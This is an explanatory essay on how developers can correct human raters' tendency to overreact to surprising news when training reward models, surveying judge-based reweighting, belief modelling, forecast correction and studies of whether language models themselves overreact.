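Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If beta is 1 for every choice, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge gives the biased choices a beta of 0.05 and the correct one 0.95, the reward model scores the correct answer about 2.6 higher. The majority no longer decides the result because the low betas give its choices little weight.

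The researchers tested the method on about 30,000 questions designed to provoke some 30 biases. They simulated raters by varying how often they labelled the biased answer as preferred, fitted a reward model to these labels, and trained a small language model on the reward. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers after training, beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers after training, beta adjusted |
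|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed betas did no better than 1 when there were three biased labels for each correct one. This is expected, because the majority of labels still determines what the model learns when every beta changes by the same factor. The middle row also shows that training amplified the bias, since 75% of the labels were wrong but about 98% of the trained model's answers were.

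The method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it sometimes mistook the less biased answer for the more biased one.

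A smaller experiment used 205 questions about eight biases. One of these, the regression fallacy, is close to overreaction, because people who commit it don't expect a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. Training with adjusted betas gave 49% correct answers, compared with about 10% for fixed betas. But only 21 questions were left for testing, far too few to show whether the method works for any single bias.

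The judge needs to consider the rater's choice as well as the situation. When the researchers based the judge's score only on whether the situation was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller test fell back to 9%. Correct and biased choices then got the same low beta, so the majority again determined the result. For the same reason, lowering beta for every comparison that follows surprising news wouldn't correct for overreaction.

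The judge would instead have to recognise which choices were overreactions, which requires knowing roughly how much the news should have changed the forecast. For A and B, it would have to know the correct forecasts. An engineer with that knowledge and a rough idea of the raters' theta could do more than discount the 62% who chose A, because those choices are what one would expect from overreacting raters who want high scores.

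## Modelling what the rater believes

An engineer who suspects that raters overreact can include the overreaction in the choice rule instead of discounting their ratings. The engineer can then correct for the raters' forecasting errors while keeping their goals as they are. But mistaken forecasts are hard to distinguish from unusual goals, because both can lead to the same choices.

### Putting theta into the choice rule

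If raters have diagnostic expectations, they value each of the two coding assistants at:

value = w × (rho × level + theta × rho × surprise)

The level is the assistant's latest test score, and w is what one point of next week's score is worth to the rater. Beta stays at 1. The engineer fits two weights to the choices, one on rho × level and one on rho × surprise. The first weight estimates w and the second estimates w × theta, so the second divided by the first estimates theta.

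In principle, two kinds of pair are enough. A's level is one point lower than B's and its surprise is two points greater. If 62% of raters choose A, the log-odds are 0.5, so:

−0.5 × w + w × theta = 0.5

In the other pair, both assistants had scored 0 the week before, so B's level and its surprise were each one point greater than A's. There, 73% chose B:

0.5 × w + 0.5 × w × theta = 1

The only solution is w = 1 and theta = 1. The engineer can now train on w × rho × level, the correct forecast weighted by the raters' own w, and B gets the higher reward. Under the standard model, the same 62% implied that raters wanted low scores.

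To calculate the surprises, the engineer must know rho and the previous week's scores, and must also assume the right kind of overreaction. Raters who believe that rho is 0.8 instead of 0.5 ignore surprises, so the fit would give a theta of 0 and a w of 1.6. The engineer would conclude that these raters forecast correctly and care a lot about test scores.

### A mistake or a preference

A second hypothetical group of raters forecasts perfectly but likes improvement for its own sake. These raters value each point of next week's score at 1 and each point by which an assistant beat expectations this week at 0.5.

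| | Raters who overreact | Raters who like improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 4 | 2 |
| Forecast for B | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Extra value of A's improvement | 0 | 2 |
| Extra value of B's improvement | 0 | 1 |
| Total value of A | 4 | 4 |
| Total value of B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share choosing A | 62% | 62% |
| Assistant that serves them better | B | A |

The two groups also agree about every other pair of assistants with this rho, so more such comparisons would not tell them apart. The choices reveal only the total weight on surprise, 0.5 per point, which could be all mistake, all preference or a mixture. If the engineer corrects the second group for overreaction, training will ignore something they really want.

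Series with a different rho can distinguish overreaction from a fixed liking for improvement. When rho is 0.8, overreacting raters put a weight of 0.8 on surprise, while a fixed liking for improvement stays at 0.5. But some people may like lasting improvement more than temporary improvement, and if their liking grows in proportion to rho, these series can't distinguish them from overreacting raters. The engineer has to rule out that preference on other grounds.

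### Why simple explanations do not help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. It explains a person's behaviour with a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and mistakes, including mistaken forecasts.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore does not rule out any reward. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, under some possible reward it loses at least half as much as the worst behaviour could.

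The usual way out of such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum. Applied to raters who choose A, they are:

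- The raters want nothing and choose A out of habit.
- The raters want only to make the choices they make, and they plan perfectly.
- The raters hate the choices they make and always do the opposite of what they want.

For every sensible explanation of a rater's choices, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another that predicts the same choices and is only a few characters longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish raters who want high test scores from raters who want low scores and always choose against their own wishes.

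Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each circumstance. Their proofs about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one.

They conclude that engineers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned by observing behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's wishes and errors. The choice rule with theta makes a normative assumption by treating all of the weight on surprise as a mistake.

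*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make one-off yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and whose preferences consist of a trade-off between different types of mistake. Under certain conditions, an observer can work out the exact trade-off even if these people do not decide optimally, and greater uncertainty makes this easier. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the set-up already assumes limits on what people can want.

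### Asking for the forecast

In the example of the two groups, one more question is enough. Raters who overreact will forecast 4 for A and 3.5 for B, and raters who like improvement will forecast 2 and 2.5. The engineer can then fit:

value = w × stated forecast + k × surprise

Here k is how much the rater likes improvement. The fit gives a w of 1 for both groups, but k is 0 for the raters who overreact and 0.5 for those who like improvement. To obtain the reward, the engineer keeps w and k and replaces the stated forecasts with correct ones. B then ranks first for the first group and A for the second.

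This method has its own normative assumption, that raters state their forecasts honestly and use the same forecasts when they rate. The assumption is fairly mild, but noise in the stated forecasts can still mislead the engineer. The surprise then helps to predict what raters really expected, so the fit gives it some weight even when raters have no liking for improvement, and part of the overreaction stays in the reward. Averaging the forecasts of several raters who saw the same material reduces this problem, as it does when testing for overreaction.

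### Separating goals from beliefs with comparisons alone

Marklund and Van Roy try to separate goals from beliefs without asking for forecasts. They consider three ways a rater might score a clip.

| Score | How the rater calculates it | Role of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Add up the rewards inside the clip | None |
| Cumulative advantage | For each move, take its value minus the value of the best available move, then add up the differences | The learner has to assume they are correct |
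| Bootstrapped return | Add up the rewards inside the clip, then add V, the rater's estimate of all later reward | They can be wrong |

Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, and the model that Knox and colleagues preferred is the cumulative advantage.

In the treasure example, suppose each step has a reward of −1. Clip A is one step to the left and clip B is two steps towards the treasure. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial return favours A whatever the rater believes. Now suppose a rater thinks the grid wraps around, and expects a further return of 9 from the left edge, where A ends, but only 6 from where B ends. The bootstrapped returns are then 8 and 4, and the rater prefers A. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can fit this choice with a high V at the left edge while keeping the inferred reward at the treasure.

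The learner can separate V from the rewards because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same place, V cancels out and the rater's choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. Once the learner knows these rewards, it can infer V from choices between clips that end in different places.

Marklund and Van Roy justify the method with two axioms:

- Some reward function describes the rater's preferences between possible futures, so that the rater prefers futures with a higher expected total.
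- The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that they imagine following it.

The future the rater imagines can be completely wrong, but it must come from a single idea of how the system behaves and how the environment responds. The rater must also believe that no clip changes how often each situation occurs in the long run.

The Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some combination of a reward and a V reproduces all of the rater's preferences between clips. Second, in every combination that does so, the reward ranks possible futures as the rater would.

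The rater's wrong beliefs don't change the ranking of futures because they only shift the reward by a constant. The proof subtracts from each reward the average that the rater expects in the long run. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. A rater who expects an average of 0.8 has relative rewards of 0.2 and −0.8, while one who expects 0.5 has 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1 in both cases, so both sets of rewards rank futures in the same order.

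The second axiom excludes raters who ignore the future altogether, but Marklund and Van Roy show how to include them by adding an imaginary state and action.

The algorithm puts the difference between two bootstrapped returns into the standard choice formula. It adjusts the reward and V together to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The reward and V can each be a table of numbers or a neural network.

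Marklund and Van Roy tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner. One simulated rater knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues needed far fewer comparisons for simulated robots, although their network could generalise from one situation to another.

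Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied one rater's V by 2, 4 or 8, because this gave the forecasts more influence on the choices. It was faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

How well the method works depends on how people choose. With unlimited data, it also finds the right reward if raters only add up the rewards they see, because V is then 0 everywhere. But if raters use the cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models recovers the right reward. This is a serious concern because the cumulative advantage predicted real people's choices well. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the clip's starting state, which would cover one version of the cumulative advantage. They tested the bootstrapped return only on simulated raters.

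### When the forecast depends on what came before

The value estimate V depends only on the last state of a clip. Raters who overestimate persistence, or who use the latest value as a guide to the average, base their forecasts only on the latest score, so V suits them as long as the state also records what kind of series it is. Diagnostic forecasts also depend on earlier expectations. Marklund and Van Roy do not discuss overreaction, so what follows is an inference from their model.

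Suppose raters watch an assistant for two weeks and value last week's score, this week's score and their forecast for next week equally. With a theta of 1 and a rho of 0.5, each extra point last week adds 1 directly but lowers the forecast by 0.25. A V that depends only on this week's score cannot represent the second effect, so the learner estimates that a point is worth 0.75 instead of 1. Shrinking the value of every score would be harmless on its own, but the cost of running the assistant does not affect the forecast and would keep its full weight. The trained system would therefore save too much money at the expense of good work. Comparing only assistants with the same final score would not help, because raters could still have different forecasts for them.

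The engineer can repair this by enlarging the state to include the last two scores. V can then represent a diagnostic forecast exactly, and the theorem applies again. But the clips have to be longer, because in a two-week clip last week's score affects both the reward and V, and the learner cannot determine how to divide the 0.75 between them. In a three-week clip, the first week's score affects only the reward, so the learner can infer that it counts in full.

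Longer clips can help distinguish overreaction from a liking for improvement. Suppose two assistants both scored 4 in each of the last three weeks, but one had scored 0 the week before and the other had scored 4. Raters know about the earlier week but judge only the last three. Those who overreact forecast 3 for both assistants, so they have no preference. For those who value each week's surprise at 0.5 per point, the assistant that improved has a first surprise of 4 and the other has a first surprise of 2, so 73% of them choose the one that improved.

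This works only if raters like improvement whenever it happens. If they care only about a strong finish, the learner will include that preference in V and treat it as a belief, and training will ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some normative assumption is still necessary.

A larger state requires more data. If there are ten possible test scores, a table for V grows from 10 entries to 100 when the state holds two scores instead of one. Two scores may also be too few, since stock analysts overreacted to news from about three years. The engineer also has to know what raters expected, which may depend on something they read or rated earlier that is not in the clip.

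Raters' expectations of the system itself can also change. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters may base them on the system's current behaviour, similar systems they have seen, or the best performance they think it could reach. A V that fits early ratings could therefore fail to fit later ones as the system improves.

The biggest obstacle to using the method with language models is that it needs clips that contain outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that it relies on people being able to see, to some extent, whether their goals are being met. When someone rates advice before anyone has followed it, almost everything that matters happens after the clip ends. The learner would then find out little about what raters want, because the ratings would mostly reflect what they expect to happen.

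### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid confusing values with errors by first having people perform tasks whose goals the researchers already know. They look for the beliefs about the environment that would make people's actions optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. They then hold these beliefs fixed to infer unknown goals in new tasks.

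A single known task is not enough to infer what a person believes about their actions, because if the goal is always the same place, the belief that every action leads straight there can explain any behaviour. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also try restricting the possible beliefs, for example by assuming that a person who presses one button expects the effect that another button really has.

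In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers used these beliefs to work out where players were trying to go and help them get there. They tested the inference of unknown rewards only on simulated people in a grid world, where it worked with the learned beliefs but not when the learner assumed that people knew the true rules.

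A developer could do something similar by asking raters which of two assistants will score higher next week. This is the same task used to calibrate beta, but the developer would also fit theta. Because the goal in this task is known, any weight on surprise must be a mistake. If raters put more weight on surprise in their ordinary ratings than this theta implies, they probably like improvement. Nobody appears to have tried this with raters. The method requires theta to be the same in both tasks, which is a weaker condition than Reddy and colleagues' requirement that the beliefs themselves stay the same.

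### Learning goals and biases together

Goals are not always known. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences and biases at the same time, using models of specific biases such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Gong and Zhang's method in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) is closer to the problem of overreacting raters because it learns from ratings. According to Marklund and Van Roy, it assumes that people rate behaviour by how far it departs from what they believe is best, and it allows those beliefs to be false.

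Such methods can fail badly if they assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. The student's mistake was a poor forecast, but a learner that models only the pull of immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

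Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. Both of their methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first also uses tasks with known rewards. The second doesn't need known rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal, so it starts with a network that plans optimally, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

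The researchers tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. The first two columns of results come from the same kind of network, trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person.

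| Simulated people | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, with known rewards | Learned, without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Unprepared for temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

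Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a wrong one. The gain was small or absent for overconfident people, who exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome. This made them more like overreacting raters than most of the others were, but the resemblance is rough because their errors did not depend on recent news.

The network also introduced errors. For people who planned optimally, an exact calculation achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Networks have improved since 2019, so this loss would probably be smaller now. Without known rewards or an optimal starting point, joint learning achieved only 2.6%, which illustrates in practice the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

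Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between assuming a bias and learning everything from data. The choice rule with theta is one example. It has one unknown number for the bias and needs no network to imitate the rater, but its results will be misleading if raters overreact for a reason other than the one it assumes.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a more general way to describe what a rater believes. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or secure. A rater's mark is then a sum over all features:

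mark = sum of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present × how much the rater likes it)

If the engineer knows what the rater believes, each rating gives one equation for the rater's preferences. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving the four equations shows that she likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1) but dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

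The same approach works for a forecast if we treat the expected score as a feature. Suppose an overreacting rater gives assistant A a mark of 4. An engineer who knows that the rater expects a score of 4 will conclude that each point is worth 1, but one who assumes the rater makes the correct forecast of 2 will conclude that each point is worth 2.

The rater's beliefs can be wrong as long as they vary enough to identify the reward. In another example, a rater marks four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater never believes a flaw is present, the marks give no information about how the rater values flaws, and are even consistent with a reward that favours flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the rater notices a flaw solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the flaw in the other piece.

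An engineer rarely knows a rater's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the true model of the rater if it can represent everything the true model can and the marks still determine a single answer. They propose building one from the internal representations of a capable AI system. To imitate the rater's beliefs, the engineer could prompt the system to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

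They describe this part as speculative and report no experiments. Their main results also assume that raters give exact marks, and the proposal loses part of its guarantee when raters only make comparisons. For overreacting raters, the imitation would have to overreact as much as they do. An AI system can imitate what people say without representing similar beliefs internally, so the engineer would still need some real forecasts from raters to check the imitation.

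### The data each method needs

All of these methods need something that an ordinary set of ratings does not contain.

| Method | Extra data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule with theta | Earlier results and the persistence of each series | Raters have diagnostic expectations and no liking for improvement |
| Choice rule with stated forecasts | Raters' forecasts for the options they compare | Raters state the forecasts they actually use |
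| Bootstrapped return, from Marklund and Van Roy | Many comparisons of clips that show outcomes, with longer clips and histories if raters react to surprises | The recorded state contains everything that affects the raters' forecasts |
| Beliefs from known goals, from Reddy and colleagues | Behaviour in several tasks with different known goals, and the true rules of the environment | People have the same beliefs in new tasks |
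| Learned planner, from Shah and colleagues | Thousands of demonstrations, most of them with known rewards in one version | People plan in the same way in similar tasks and, in the other version, are close to optimal |
| Belief models, from Lang and Forré | A model of what raters believe about each item, and items varied enough for them to notice every important feature | A rater's mark is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present |

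## Correcting, assisting or replacing the rater's forecast

Modelling a rater's beliefs leaves the mistaken forecast in the rating and accounts for it afterwards. A developer can instead keep the mistake out of the rating by having someone else make the forecast, helping raters forecast better, or correcting their forecast before using it.

### Rating outcomes instead of prospects

Raters can say how good each possible outcome would be while a statistical model, or a forecaster with a tested record, supplies the probabilities. The developer then combines the two:

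value of an option = sum of (probability of each outcome × how good raters think it is)

Suppose raters find a coding assistant useful only if it scores above 3 next week. They give that outcome 10 points and any other outcome 0. Suppose also that actual scores vary around the correct forecasts, 2 for A and 2.5 for B, with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring above 3, from a statistical model | 31% | 40% |
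| Resulting value | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Chance of scoring above 3, from overreacting raters | 69% | 60% |
| Resulting value | 6.9 | 6.0 |

The method also helps to tell a mistake from a preference. Suppose raters compare two complete records, one that rises from 0 to 4 and one that stays at 4, and know that the developer will retire both assistants afterwards. The raters have nothing to forecast, so those who choose the first record must like improvement for its own sake.

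Outside such simple cases, outcomes are hard to list. If a shopkeeper asks whether to close after a bad month, the answer could affect debts, employees, health and family life. A list that covers only sales produces a reward that ignores the rest. Even ten yes-or-no facts combine into 1,024 outcomes, too many to rate one by one, so the developer has to make an assumption about how the values of those facts combine. Most outcomes also aren't final. A rater values a shop still being open in a year mainly for what they expect it to earn later, and they may overreact in forming that expectation too. The statistical model may also leave out something a rater would notice in the text, such as a plan that breaks a local law.

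The forecaster must also predict what the AI system will do, which training will change. Dandekar and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice between gaining 10 and losing 10. The risky action is better only if the trained system will make the second choice correctly more than half the time, which nobody knows for certain before training.

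### Helping people to forecast

If raters have to keep forecasting, the developer can try to improve their forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, used four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to study a training module that took less than an hour. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012) describes an experiment in which 308 people forecast several variables, including the Dow share index. The researcher told one random group how often changes of various sizes had occurred in the previous year, another how far off its predictions had been the week before, and a third nothing extra. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, told people the actual level of inflation after they had forecast it.

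Afrouzi and colleagues measured overreaction, which none of these studies did. In their tests with random numbers, 198 participants saw a red line at the average and 161 had to click on an older value before each forecast. In a separate comparison, they examined the effect of a grey dot that reminded participants of their own earlier forecast for the same period.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Result |
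|---|---|---|
| Under an hour of training (Chang and colleagues) | General accuracy | Brier scores 6% to 11% better |
| Base rates, or feedback on past errors (The Monkey Cage) | General accuracy | Forecasts 10% or 15% more accurate |
| Feedback on outcomes (Niu and Harvey) | Forecasts of inflation that were too high, and overconfidence | Both errors shrank, and the gain lasted after feedback stopped |
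| Own earlier forecast kept in view (Afrouzi and colleagues) | Overreaction | Implied rho of 0.62 instead of 0.63 when the true rho was 0.2, and 0.85 instead of 0.89 when it was 0.6 |
| Line at the average (Afrouzi and colleagues) | Overreaction | Reduced, as the researchers' model predicted |
| Click on an older value (Afrouzi and colleagues) | Overreaction | Reduced, as the researchers' model predicted |

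The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person can improve this score by being less careless or less confident while still overreacting to news, so the first three rows are only indirect evidence about overreaction.

Feedback may also fail to correct this kind of error. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) reports that people in a laboratory task kept neglecting base rates even as feedback accumulated that could have corrected them. Base-rate neglect is close to the mistake of the doctor who overestimates the chance of a rare disease after a positive test. People also kept overreacting to random numbers even though they saw each outcome. A developer whose raters judge advice would first have to create the feedback, for example with practice cases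 whose outcomes are known. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* cites studies in which people still made better judgments up to three months after training, so a developer might not need to repeat such practice every week.

It is unclear whether asking raters for their expectation before showing them the news reduces overreaction, though it could make them notice how far they have moved. In the closest test, some participants could see their earlier forecast as a grey dot, which made almost no difference. Everyone in that comparison had made the earlier forecast, so the test shows that a reminder does little, but not whether stating an expectation helps people who would otherwise not have formed one.

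There is no direct evidence on longer histories. Afrouzi and colleagues showed every participant 40 past values. They list earlier experiments that showed people between 5 and 100,000 values, but those experiments also used different kinds of series. A longer history might not help much, since participants underused the 40 values they had.

In the researchers' model, the red line and the click should reduce overreaction at every rho below 1 because they give people a second clue about the long-run average. Stating the average in the instructions had a weak effect, so where the information appears seems to matter. A developer could draw an assistant's long-run average on the chart of its test scores, or make raters open last year's accounts before they judge advice about one bad month. Nobody appears to have tried this with raters, and it isn't obvious where to put a red line when they are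 judging text.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

A developer who collects raters' forecasts can also adjust them. If raters have diagnostic expectations, the formula for their forecasts, solved for the correct forecast, is:

correct forecast = (rater's forecast + theta × correct forecast before the news) / (1 + theta)

For A, this gives (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, and for B it gives (3.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.5. Both are right. But a developer who knows rho and the correct earlier forecast could have calculated these numbers without asking any raters. Correction is more useful when raters have information that the statistical model lacks, such as what an essay or a business plan contains.

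In that case, the developer can use past forecasts whose outcomes are known, fit the line from the test for overreaction, and apply it to new forecasts:

corrected forecast = second forecast + a + b × revision

In the boiler example, b was −0.5, and raters raised their estimate of the chance of a dead boiler from 10% to 50%. With a at 0, the corrected chance is 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30%, which is the right answer. Noise can make accurate raters look as though they overreact, but this is less of a problem when correcting forecasts. A noisy forecast should get less weight whatever causes the noise, and the fitted slope makes that adjustment. However, the slope has to be fitted to the same kind of forecast it will correct. A slope fitted to single raters will overcorrect the average of 25 raters, which contains much less noise.

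The correction fails if theta differs between raters and the developer uses one value for all of them. Suppose half of the raters have a theta of 1 and half forecast correctly, so the developer uses the average, 0.5. If an overreacting rater judges A and an accurate one judges B, the corrected forecasts are 2.7 and 2.2, and A still comes first. Estimating theta for each rater would solve this, but it would require many more practice forecasts.

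Differences between tasks are harder to handle. Participants who saw random numbers forecast as if rho were 0.85 when it was 0.6, so a developer might multiply all their forecasts by 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71. This would lower the lucky assistant's forecast from 4.5 to 3.2 and the improved assistant's from 4.0 to 2.8. The lucky assistant still has the higher forecast, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number can't change their order.

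A correction can even have the wrong sign. The professional forecasters with a slope of +0.33 for unemployment should have revised their forecasts by about a third more than they did. A correction fitted to their forecasts of nominal economic growth, where the slope was −0.26, would instead shrink those revisions by about a quarter. Afrouzi and colleagues show how one person could both overreact and underreact. They extend their model to people who perceive the latest value imprecisely and therefore react to only part of it. Suppose people register 80% of the latest value's distance from the average and take half of what they register as their estimate of the average. Their forecasts then imply a rho of 0.4 when the true rho is 0, an overreaction, and 0.8 when it is 1, an underreaction.

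How much people overreact also depends on the setting. In an experiment by Linta, participants overreacted much less when the simulated economy counteracted their forecasts, as a central bank does when it raises interest rates to counter inflation. A slope estimated from practice cases is therefore safest to use on material that closely resembles those cases.

### Averaging raters

Averaging removes random error but leaves the error that raters share:

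expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + noise variance / number of raters

Raters with a theta of 1 forecast 4 for A instead of 2, so their shared error is 2. If each forecast also contains independent noise with a variance of 4, the expected squared error is 8 for one rater and 4.16 for the average of 25. It never falls below 4, however many raters the developer hires. Averages of large groups also vary little from one group to the next, which can make a wrong forecast look trustworthy.

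The median forecast in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues behaved this way when everybody had the same information. But when group members know different things, their average forecast can underreact. Combining raters who make opposite mistakes would also help, but only if the developer knows enough about them to choose the right mixture.

Adding forecasters can make an average forecast worse. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where 0 means equally good. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The difference reflects the bots' skill rather than overreaction in particular, but it shows that errors in a large group don't always cancel out.

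### Whether language models overreact

A developer can replace the raters with an AI judge, or have people keep rating and use an AI system only for the forecast. Either way, the AI's forecasts need the same scrutiny as the raters' forecasts.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment with random numbers on Qwen3-32B, an open model. The table gives the slopes from regressing the model's forecast errors on its forecast revisions.

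| Version of the model | Slope when rho = 0 | Slope when rho = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Told to be a sophisticated rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warned about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on correct forecasts | −0.073 | −0.027 |

The instructions helped little. After fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples, which cost a few hundred dollars, the slopes were not significantly different from 0. Gao and colleagues tested the tuned model on new series, but these had the same six values of rho, so the result does not show that the improvement would carry over to judging advice.

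The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. When rho is 0, no news justifies a revision, and two forecasts that vary independently by the same amount produce a slope of −0.5, however large that amount is. The slope therefore shows that the model's forecasts moved when they should not have, but not how far. The researchers also asked for the expected change from the latest value instead of the next value, which may have tied the forecasts more closely to the latest value.

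In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by estimating the rho that forecasts imply. They showed charts of the series to six models that are now old. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost correctly, while smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overreacted much as people do. The three larger models did overreact when they forecast five periods ahead. Telling them the form of the rule behind the series made their next-period forecasts worse, although the same information had made no significant difference to people.

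Newer models overreact in at least one demanding task. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models plan simulated experiments, such as a search for the best version of a protein. In each of several rounds, the models saw a batch of results and chose the next batch to test. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and, separately, from its choices.

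The researchers' test relies on the fact that rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would already have made it. The researchers also compared how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed. For example, a belief that swings from 50% to 70% and back has moved a great deal without becoming more certain. They corrected both measures for noise. Beliefs moved too much on every dataset they could analyse, even with all chemical names and descriptions removed. The excess was largest after the first results.

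Studies of how models forecast when given news have mixed results. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed (2025)* describes a model that correctly predicted a share index would fall back towards its usual level, then changed its answer after reading headlines about record highs. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)*, however, models that read news gave more cautious probabilities than prediction markets did. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested small open models on 1,613 pairs, each made up of a forecasting question and a news article. The models usually changed their forecasts much less than the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did. The crowd may have been responding to more than the one article, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so this is limited evidence about the systems a developer would use today.

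Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions (2025)* found that language models, like people, overreact in stable settings, where most changes are temporary, and underreact in unstable ones, where more changes last. On average, the models were closer to the best forecasts than people were. Their errors resemble the human pattern of overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence, so a single correction applied to every task could fail for an AI forecaster, as it does for people.

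### How accurate AI forecasters are

An AI forecaster doesn't have to be perfect to improve on raters. In October 2025, the best model tested in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records (lower scores are better). Models already did better than the public, who are probably more like most raters.

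By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. In *Good Judgment's Not So Fast*, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions objects to comparing AI systems with a fixed human baseline.

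The results Wilson published in December 2026 avoid this problem because people and bots competed in the same season. The professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from significant, compared with 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

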